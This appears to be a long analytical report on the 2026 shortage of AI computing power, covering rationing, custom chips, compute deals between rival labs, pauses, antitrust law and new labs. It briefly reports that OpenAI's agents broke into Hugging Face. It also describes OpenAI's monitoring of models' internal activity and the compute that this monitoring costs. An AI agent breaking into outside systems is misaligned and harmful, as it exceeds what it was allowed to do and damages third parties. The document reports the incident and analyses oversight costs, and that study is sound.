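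But Kim's prediction came true as well. Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity, which contributed to the jump in its costs. It could get that capacity only because other companies had working machines they were willing to rent out. When nobody has spare chips, even a lab with eager customers and plenty of money has to wait for factories to make more.

The two views apply to different situations. Brockman assumes that the labs' models are about equally good, in which case customers have little reason to wait for one lab if another has room for them. Thompson assumes that one product is more attractive, but he concedes that supply might matter most if more compute is what makes a product better. A lead in quality can disappear in weeks, so a lab that relies on demand has to keep improving its product to stay ahead. A lab that relies on supply has to commit to compute contracts that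 last for years, and it may order too much or too little.

### Rationing inside the labs

Once a lab has its chips, it has to decide which customers and projects will use them. The simplest way to ration them is a usage limit, which stops a subscriber who has sent too many requests. Anthropic raised its limits for programmers in May, when it got new capacity from SpaceX, according to 量子位. A lab can also refuse new subscribers, as OpenAI did in September with its most expensive ChatGPT plan.

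Labs can also ration less visibly, by giving worse answers that take less computation. Thompson reports that in April many users accused Anthropic of doing this with Claude over the previous month. Users can easily mistake a run of bad answers for a worse model, so complaints alone don't prove it. This kind of rationing would be worse for customers than a clear limit, because they couldn't tell what they were paying for.

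Higher prices discourage the least valuable requests and bring in money for more chips. Thompson expected Anthropic to charge more as its compute became more expensive, and for most of 2026 it did charge nearly twice as much as OpenAI. Subscriptions weaken the effect of higher prices because customers who pay a fixed monthly fee have no reason to save compute until they reach a usage limit.

In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but offered it only to selected organisations. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system, and that defenders needed time to fix them. Thompson accepts that such models are dangerous but suspects that a shortage of compute was also a reason, since Anthropic did not have enough to offer a demanding new model to all its subscribers. A small group of rich customers would use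 less compute and pay more for it.

Both reasons probably mattered in April. In June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. The two should take about the same computation to run, so safety explains that restriction better than a compute shortage does.

Thompson says that keeping the best model from the public also stops rivals from training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If distillation makes open-weight models better, companies that run them can pay more for chips. By preventing it, Anthropic could make compute cheaper for itself. That could work in principle, but Anthropic would want to stop distillation even if chips were plentiful.

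Some products disappear. OpenAI ended Sora, its video generator, in the same year it turned towards business customers. Making a video takes far more computation than writing a paragraph, and companies pay well for agents that write code. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX has pushed aside Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Elon Musk has warned engineers that he could fire them for wasting GPUs.

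### Google's researchers and Google's customers

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but its staff still compete for it. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (The Star, May 2026) reported that some researchers felt they were losing chips to paying customers, while the search and cloud businesses wanted the same TPUs. Access to compute affected which projects researchers chose and which managers they sided with. Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for deciding who got what.

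Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, said researchers need so much computing power because they have to try new ideas "at a big enough scale", in remarks quoted by The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026). An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a researcher without many chips can't find out whether it is any good. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with several other prominent researchers. 量子位 says that a lack of compute contributed to Hassabis's decision, but it is retelling other reports.

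The best-documented case is that of Noam Shazeer, whom Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back from the company he had founded. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in October (Clark, Woo and colleagues, *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, 2026). He may have had other reasons to leave, but the order of events suggests that pay and prestige were not enough to keep him at Google without chips.

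That month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on the company's compute, even when this limits what Google Cloud can sell. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that the cloud business had nevertheless grown by 82% in a year. Pichai's rule and the complaints from May could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Google may have changed its priorities over the summer. The rule also doesn't rank projects within frontier research, so Shazeer's team could lose its chips to another team in the same lab.

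Mowshowitz suspects that Google's sales of TPUs to Anthropic reflect a similar struggle between its cloud business, which wants customers, and its AI lab, which wants to beat Anthropic. Because of Google's size, its managers make many of the decisions that buyers and sellers would make elsewhere, but its researchers still face the shortage.

### Why labs design their own chips

A lab that designs its own accelerator hopes to pay less than Nvidia charges. Huang puts Nvidia's profit margin at about 70%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $30. If a lab could get its own chip for $30, the chip would be better value than Nvidia's even if it did only half as much work.

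Huang replies that labs can't get a custom chip for $30. They usually hire a company such as Broadcom to help turn their design into a finished chip, and he says margins on these chips are around 65%. A chip that costs $30 to make then sells for $86, which is 14% less than Nvidia's. At that price, it has to do at least 86% as much work as Nvidia's to be worth buying. Huang is talking about his competitors, but if he is roughly right, a lab needs a good design as well as a cheaper supplier.

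A lab that has a one-gigawatt site and can't get another wants the chip that does the most work per watt, even if a less efficient chip is cheaper. Huang says Nvidia's chips are the best on this measure and challenges Google and Amazon to enter theirs in a public benchmark. Their absence doesn't show that their chips are worse, since both companies use many of them internally and have less need to advertise.

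A specialised chip can also suit AI better. A TPU gives more of its area than a general-purpose GPU does to multiplication, the operation AI mostly needs, but it is less flexible. Huang argues that the largest gains come from new algorithms, which researchers can try more easily on a general-purpose chip. Yet Google trains Gemini mainly on TPUs, and Anthropic has used them for Claude, so the limitation hasn't kept either lab from the frontier.

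Anthropic's choice of chips had as much to do with money as with engineering. Huang says that Anthropic needed billions of dollars from a supplier in its early years, and that Google and Amazon invested when Nvidia couldn't. In return, Anthropic used their chips. Huang regrets that Nvidia didn't invest then, and it has since reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. He also claims that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but this ignores Google's own use of TPUs.

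None of these reasons means that the world gets more compute. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers of AI processors, all of them for Nvidia, and each wafer provides one unit of computing power. OpenAI then persuades TSMC to use 20 of the wafers for its own chip, which leaves 80 for Nvidia's customers to share. If OpenAI's chip does 20% more work per wafer, the total rises to 104 units. If it does 20% less, the total falls to 96. OpenAI might want even the worse chip, because it would control 16 units outright and could stop waiting for Nvidia's chips.

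If memory is scarcer than processors, a chip design that needs less memory for the same work could bring a larger gain, because the same supply of memory would support more computing. A lab could also add to the supply of chips by using a factory with spare capacity, or an older manufacturing process that other AI companies don't want.

Software can make it easier to switch between chips, but it doesn't increase the supply of them either. In October, Google launched TorchTPU, which helps programs written with PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models, run on TPUs. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as an attack on Nvidia's position. If TorchTPU works, more companies will want TPUs and Nvidia may have to charge less, but TSMC will still have the same number of wafers to divide between TPUs and Nvidia's chips.

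Over several years, a new chip designer could increase supply by giving factories another reason to expand, but Nvidia is better placed to do this. Huang says suppliers trust his forecasts because they know he can sell what they make, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's purchase commitments to reach $250 billion. A lab with its first chip can't offer the same assurance. It may have to pay in advance or find a partner such as Broadcom that already has a place in TSMC's queue.

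## Does scarcity stop rival labs from cooperating?

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built to train its competing model, Grok. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Only three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil". SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still rented the chips to a rival rather than keeping them, which suggests that a shortage doesn't simply set labs against each other.

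SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its share sale, confirms the rent of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. The rent also covers capacity at a newer site, Colossus II, and the two sites together give Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs. If the 105,000 extra chips draw as much power as other recent Nvidia chips, Anthropic was renting about 560 megawatts for $15 billion a year. That is about $27 billion per gigawatt a year, a little over twice the usual long-term price, rather than the four times it appears to be when only Colossus 1 is counted.

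Anthropic badly needed the chips. Dario Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned to grow tenfold a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. If Anthropic used all 560 megawatts to serve customers and earned Dylan Patel's figure of $50 million a year per megawatt, it would take in $28 billion a year, nearly twice the rent.

SpaceX, by contrast, had more computing power than it was using. It had moved Grok's training to Colossus II, and Grok had too few users to fill the older site. Axios cites a report that the company was getting only 11% of the potential work out of its chips, though weak demand may be only part of the reason. Anthropic's rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, whereas SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX was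 also about to sell shares to the public, and it might have had to write down the value of idle chips by billions of dollars.

The deal is a weaker counterexample than it looks. A contest for chips is zero-sum only if all the chips are in use and the labs earn similar amounts from them, and neither was true in Memphis. As Axios points out, Musk wouldn't have rented out the chips if he had faced the same demand as Amodei. The two companies also shared an opponent, OpenAI, which Musk was suing. Some of the customers Anthropic could now serve might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, so OpenAI may have lost part of what the two companies gained.

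### When the landlord is a rival

The lease could end long before 2029. According to SpaceX's prospectus, either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk calls it a 180-day lease. That is about three months plus 90 days, so he may have been describing the same terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value of the full three years, but The Next Web calculates six months' rent at no more than $7.5 billion.

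Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short rental term and might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". Anthropic is therefore most likely to lose them when they would be hardest to replace. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two and a half to four months' rent. If nobody else had machines to spare, Anthropic would also lose the customers it could no longer serve.

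Musk also claimed the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes this in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), calls it a new kind of supply-chain risk, because Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A supplier could in principle make AI safer by refusing to serve careless labs, but other people would have little reason to trust Musk's judgement, because he has a competing lab that might benefit if Anthropic lost its chips. Anthropic might also hesitate to publish an embarrassing test of Grok while it depended on Musk for compute.

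Anthropic still rented more compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of similar risks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from the compute it orders.

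Anthropic has tried to make its suppliers easier to replace. It spent years building software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. But it still relies on rivals, since Google and Amazon could provide up to $35 billion of financing for its infrastructure.

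### What a pause costs

Labs can rent chips to each other and still compete, but pausing development is a bigger sacrifice. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10 to 15 billion a year, so leaving it idle for two weeks wastes about $0.4 to 0.6 billion. If that compute would otherwise have earned $50 million per megawatt a year from customers, the lab loses about $1.9 billion in revenue.

But a lab that pauses training can use many of its chips to serve customers, and during a shortage it has customers waiting. The pause could then bring in money, although it would delay the next model. Pausing releases instead would free no training chips, and the lab would give up sales of a better product.

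Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet, until engineers had made the machines more secure.

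OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for more than two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Patel's remark therefore overstated how much OpenAI stopped and understated how long the largest run was delayed.

OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Suppose it had four gigawatts of compute in August and the two-week pause idled 10% of it, the share Patel thinks labs use to develop models for release. The wasted rent would be $150 million to $230 million, or about a day and a half of rent on all its compute. OpenAI could have reduced that by giving the machines other work. For a short pause, the delay probably matters more to a lab than the rent.

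### What happens when one lab slows down

A shortage changes who benefits from the delay. In the earlier example of 100 chips, labs A and B each train on 40, and users spend $100 on the output of the other 20. The rent is $5 a chip, so each lab pays $200.

If A cuts its training to 25 chips, the rent falls to $2.86 per chip, and B's bill for the same 40 chips drops to $114. If B keeps spending $200, it can train on 50 chips, gaining ten of the 15 that A gave up. When chips are plentiful, B could have rented ten more anyway, so B gains only time from A's pause.

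If both labs cut back to 25 chips, at $2 each, together they save the $300 that the race had cost them. But each is then tempted to cheat. If A keeps its promise, B can go back to 40 chips for an extra $64, compared with $129 if A had stayed at 40. A shortage therefore makes a joint slowdown more profitable for the labs but also makes the agreement cheaper to break.

Real labs would feel these effects more slowly, because they rent much of their compute at prices fixed for years. They would still notice them when they signed their next contracts.

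Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was ahead (Quartz, 2026). It wanted several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus.

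### Safety work that uses chips

Some safety work uses compute every day. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has expanded a monitoring system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

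If a lab has 120 chips, can't get any more, and needs 20 of them for monitoring, it can use only 100 for the work being monitored. Over a year, the monitoring takes as much compute as the lab would lose by stopping those 100 chips for about ten weeks. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt a year, using 200 megawatts to monitor a gigawatt of work could displace $10 billion of annual revenue.

A rival that skips the monitoring can do a fifth more work with the same chips, so labs have a reason to want a rule that makes every lab monitor. Monitoring also has some commercial value because a lab whose agents break into other companies loses customers and faces lawsuits.

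A shortage of computing power makes it harder for a lab to justify safety research that it publishes. The lab uses its own chips for the work, while its competitors can read the results without giving up any of theirs. When chips are scarce, the lab gives up more valuable uses of them to do the research, and its competitors still get the same benefit.

Labs rarely say how much compute their safety researchers get. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The promise was also smaller than it seemed because OpenAI's compute was growing so fast. If it tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be under 1% of the total three years later.

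During the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to move research that used Astra into more secure environments before the work could resume, and it moved safety and alignment projects first. A lab's managers can choose to protect safety research from a shortage, but that choice is easier to make for a few weeks after an accident than for years.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

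Tests like these need very little compute. A million test conversations of 10,000 output tokens each would use ten billion tokens, which cost $400,000 at the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2. That is about a thousandth of the cost of leaving a gigawatt of computing capacity idle for two weeks. Tests in which agents work for hours cost more, but a shortage of chips wouldn't be a good excuse for refusing to run them.

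Labs have other reasons to be careful about letting rivals test their models. A rival that tests a model before its release learns when it is coming out and how good it is, and can use a bad result to promote itself. These problems exist even when chips are plentiful, but a lab has more to lose from a leak if the rival can use what it learns to win scarce chips.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. That month, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A shared scale takes almost no computing power, and each lab benefits if the others recognise a dangerous jailbreak sooner.

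### Why refuse a paying customer?

A leading lab earns money when it sells a competitor access to its model, but the competitor may learn from the model's answers. *The Power Game* works out when the sale is worthwhile. Suppose each unit of the leader's output is worth twice as much as the buyer's own. The leader can then charge up to twice what the output costs to produce, and at that price $100 million of sales brings a profit of $50 million. It should sell if the buyer's learning will cost it less than that later.

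If the leader's output is worth only 10% more than the buyer's, the profit on the same sales is $9 million, and selling is a mistake if the buyer learns even a little. If it is worth ten times as much, the profit is $90 million, and the leader may also lose less from the buyer's progress because it is so far ahead. In this model, labs refuse to sell to close rivals but may sell to distant ones.

Two cases fit this pattern, though they are too few to prove the theory. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarks and safety tests. Meta, whose models were further behind, remained a customer, and Dylan Patel mentions a rumour that it once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business.

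A shortage of computing power reduces how much money a lab loses by refusing to serve a rival. If Anthropic has spare chips and turns away $100 million of business from a rival, it loses the profit on that business. But if chips are short and other customers are waiting, it can earn the same money by serving them, without teaching the rival anything.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported show how little a lab can earn from such a sale. If the 16 million answers that the Chinese labs allegedly collected had 2,000 tokens each, they would cost $1.6 million in total at $50 per million tokens. A lab would give up that income to keep its methods from a competitor, but catching the buyers is difficult when they hide behind thousands of accounts. The lab also can't ban distillation altogether, since labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

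Stopping distillation could also make compute cheaper, as Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery. If weaker bids from companies that run open-weight models lowered the price by $1 million per megawatt a year, a lab would save $1 billion a year on every gigawatt it rented at the market price. By the same reasoning, Thompson thinks Meta should give away its Muse models, which would leave frontier labs with less power over prices and more competition for compute. Sharing a model can therefore be a move against other labs even when it helps the model's users.

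Labs have a similar reason to keep efficient methods secret. A discovery that gets a third more work from each chip is worth as much to a five-gigawatt lab as 1.7 extra gigawatts, or about $20 billion a year at the long-term price. Publishing it would give a rival of the same size an equal gain, which the rival could use to bid for more chips.

### What may competitors agree to?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". As Lawfare explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

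Ordinary compute leases and tests of public models raise fewer antitrust problems because they leave each lab free to set its own prices and release its own products. According to Lawfare, the law is less certain when labs share unreleased models or private safety research, and a coordinated pause is a hard case. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of verified pause Anthropic proposed.

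Labs may not be able to justify cooperating just by arguing that racing is dangerous. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful. A narrow rule, such as a test that every model must pass before release, would probably be easier to defend than a general promise to slow down.

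A shortage makes a joint pause look more suspicious because, even if the labs sincerely want to prevent a disaster, they also save money at their suppliers' expense. In the 100-chip example, the $300 that the labs save when they both cut their training comes from the chips' owners. Competing buyers who agree to buy less, and so push down the price, can break the law without ever discussing what they charge customers.

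*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to arrange a pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities, which differ in legal risk. Each lab could decide for itself under public pressure, leaving no agreement to challenge under antitrust law. If labs instead promised one another to pause, that would clearly be an agreement. They could also hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any lab's model fails its tests, which would make the conditions clearer but would still be an agreement. Or the law could require every lab to run the tests and pause if a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing* calls the idea promising but names antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

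Labs that cooperate risk being sued. On 12 September, the leaders of four labs endorsed slower development. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the labs faced an antitrust case over an alleged plan to slow AI down that could have harmed paying subscribers. In US courts, similar public statements alone don't prove an agreement. Lehane's remark about weeks of talks may help the plaintiffs show that some of the labs were in contact, but the plaintiffs would still have to show what the labs agreed to do.

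A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would let labs share information about threats without breaking antitrust law, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). It wouldn't cover a joint pause. Sharing information about threats uses few chips, so a shortage does little to discourage it.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, addresses whether existing law can tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether the agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance could help labs that want to share test results or unreleased models, because legal uncertainty may be all that stops them.

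Scarcity gives a lab good reasons to rent out idle chips and few reasons to refuse tests that use little computing power. But a lab that slows down alone may lose chips to its rivals, so a pause needs more than guidance. Labs need a binding agreement most for a pause, which is also where competition law is least likely to allow one. A government could remove the need for that agreement by requiring every lab to pause under the same conditions.

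## Can a new lab still reach the frontier?

Any agreement among today's labs, or rule that binds them, would also have to cover labs that don't exist yet. xAI had reached third place by late 2024, 17 months after it was founded. A lab founded in 2026 faces higher rents for computing power, longer contracts and a wait for its machines. Investors have still put billions of dollars into new labs, and some of these labs have released respectable models, but none has come near first place.

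### What an entrant has to pay for

A new lab's main cost is compute, not researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. Two hundred of them would cost $70 million a year, roughly the rent on a gigawatt of compute for two days. Famous researchers such as Noam Shazeer cost far more, and they may leave if they don't get enough chips.

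A frontier training run costs less than the leading labs' budgets suggest. Anthropic's main run for Mythos drew under 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost $400 million at the usual long-term price. But a new lab also needs compute for experiments to decide what to train. Keeping 200 megawatts all year, with two months for the run and ten for experiments, would cost $2.4 billion.

A new lab would have to pay for all of this even if chips were plentiful, but the shortage has made the terms worse. The table compares the usual long-term price with the price Anthropic pays SpaceX for machines that were already running. It assumes that the provider requires 30% in advance, the most that some cloud companies now ask of smaller customers.

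| For 200 megawatts | Usual long-term price | SpaceX's price to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a year | $2.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Three-year commitment | $7.2 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 30% in advance | $2.2 billion | $4.9 billion |

The long commitment may be harder for a new lab than the higher rent. When cloud companies had spare chips in 2025, a lab could rent some, test its ideas and stop if they failed. Now it may have to promise to pay rent for several years before it knows whether its ideas work. The lenders who pay for data centres rely on that promise and have little reason to trust a company without revenue, which is presumably why some cloud companies ask for a guarantor.

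A new lab can also fall further behind while it waits for its machines. Suppose a lab ordered 200 megawatts of computing power at the start of 2026, a tenth of the roughly two gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic each had. If the machines arrive a year later, when each leader has nearly six gigawatts, the new lab will have about a thirtieth as much as either.

These terms may have eased a little in November, mainly for groups of up to about 5,000 chips. But 5,000 chips draw only about 12 megawatts, so they help a lab with early experiments but not with a training run the size of Mythos.

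### Three labs founded since 2024

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have each found a different way to get started.

| Lab | Money | Compute | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Google's TPUs at first, then a large supply from Nvidia | None by late August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion in 2025, then an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | At least one gigawatt from Nvidia, starting in early 2027 | Inkling (July 2026), Inkling 2 Small (November) |
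| Reflection | In talks in June 2026 to raise $2.5 billion | $150 million a month of SpaceX's compute | Beam (October 2026) |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI with two colleagues in June 2024. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI had no revenue when Nvidia invested in July 2026, and only 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. If the leading labs triple their compute in that time, SSI's compute relative to theirs will still roughly triple.

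The $12 billion that SSI has reportedly raised would rent a gigawatt of compute for a year. SSI can use all its compute for research because it has no customers to serve, while a leading lab uses about 40% for inference. SSI is also betting on a different method. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, Sutskever thinks ever larger language models bring diminishing returns, and wants a way of learning closer to the brain's. That is a sensible bet for a small lab, since copying the leaders with less compute would probably leave it behind them. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's first product might be close.

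Thinking Machines, run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced a one-gigawatt deal with Nvidia in March (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). One gigawatt was then about half of what OpenAI or Anthropic had. By early 2027, when the first machines should arrive, it will be less than a fifth of what either company has.

Thinking Machines Lab released a model without waiting for those machines. *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The lab acknowledges that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It wants companies to adapt Inkling to their own work, and it sells a service for doing so.

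Thinking Machines Lab's second generation of models is closer to the frontier. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a test in which models had ten hours to speed up programs that run on GPUs. Inkling 2 Small solved about 54 of the 69 tasks, compared with 60 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 63 for GPT-6 Astra. On broader coding tests, it was about level with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had unveiled four months earlier. The lab chose these comparisons itself and may have favored its own model, but it included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests that both had taken. Investors seem satisfied. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) reports that the company is seeking a valuation of 260 billion yuan, or about $38 billion.

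Reflection, a lab founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, rents its chips from SpaceX, a competitor. It agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, $150 million a month would rent only about 67 megawatts of computing capacity. *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议* (杨) adds that Reflection was in talks to raise $2.5 billion, which would cover about 17 months' rent, and that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The short notice period protects Reflection if it runs out of money, but it also lets SpaceX cut off Reflection's computing power.

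Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. It has 501B parameters (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*) and is meant to compete with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). GLM-5.2 had been available since at least July and had never led the field. Reflection may not need to lead it either, because it already has deals with several US government agencies (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*), and some of them would presumably prefer not to run a Chinese model.

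### Why Nvidia invests in its customers

Nvidia has invested in all three labs. Suppose it invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At a profit margin of 70%, those chips cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to supply. If Nvidia has chips to spare, its $5 billion stake therefore costs it only $1.5 billion. During a shortage, another customer would have paid $5 billion for the same chips, so the stake costs Nvidia the full $5 billion.

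Nvidia must therefore expect the stake itself to pay off, or want something else from these deals. SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs, so the investment won a customer from a competing chip designer. It also gave Nvidia an unusual look at SSI's secret research. In the long run, Nvidia benefits from having many labs that need its chips, because Google, Amazon and OpenAI all design their own. When chips are scarce, an extra lab mostly benefits chip sellers, which gives Nvidia, unlike customers, a reason to pay for a new lab's entry.

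Investors have supplied chips as well as money. In 2023, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (who later co-founded SSI) set up a cluster of 2,512 H100s for the startups they funded, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly planned to collect more than 20,000 GPUs for its own startups. A fund can sign one large contract and divide the chips among startups that couldn't have made the commitment alone. But even 20,000 recent chips draw only about 50 megawatts, so a fund like this can help a lab get started but is too small to take it to the frontier.

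This financing affects which labs can enter the market, though it doesn't create more chips. A new lab that Nvidia doesn't favour will find it harder to get a guarantor, a contract and a place in the queue for chips.

### Meta and Amazon arrive late

Dylan Patel considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic for compute, because they can build data centres before they have customers. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has to persuade a lender that its models will succeed. Patel leaves out Google, although Google DeepMind may have had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

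A shortage makes entry safer for a company that owns chips. If Meta's Muse models fail, Meta can rent its chips to Anthropic for more than they cost, as SpaceX did when Grok had too few users. Reflection rents its chips, so it can't recover that money if its models fail. An owner gives up a large rental income while it keeps trying, but it can stop at any time.

Owning chips hasn't been enough to produce a leading model. Meta had roughly 85% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, but it still trails the three leaders. Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open scored below Inkling 2 Small on all five coding tests where Thinking Machines Lab lists scores for both.

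Meta isn't really new, either. By Raschka's measure, its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed model in July 2024. Meta then fell further behind, hired a new team at great expense and started again with Muse.

Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out four weeks earlier, even though Amazon runs the world's largest cloud and Moonshot has so few chips that it had to turn away subscribers. Most of Amazon's machines serve its cloud customers, including Anthropic, so its own lab may have had far fewer chips than Amazon's size suggests, but it can't have been as short of them as Moonshot was.

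Very rich companies can enter late and get within about six months of the frontier, as Meta and Amazon did. Both paid for it with profits from other businesses, so their example doesn't show that companies without such profits could do the same.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether labs this far behind can catch up by using compute more efficiently. A more efficient method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If it makes everyone's chips twice as productive, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

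One way to catch up is to invent better methods. A shortage of chips pushes a lab to use them more efficiently, and a small lab can risk an unusual design more easily because a failed run costs it less. DeepSeek, for example, found a more compact way to store a model's working memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But testing ideas at a large scale takes compute that a small lab lacks. The leading labs also pay better, with junior researchers earning around twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China.

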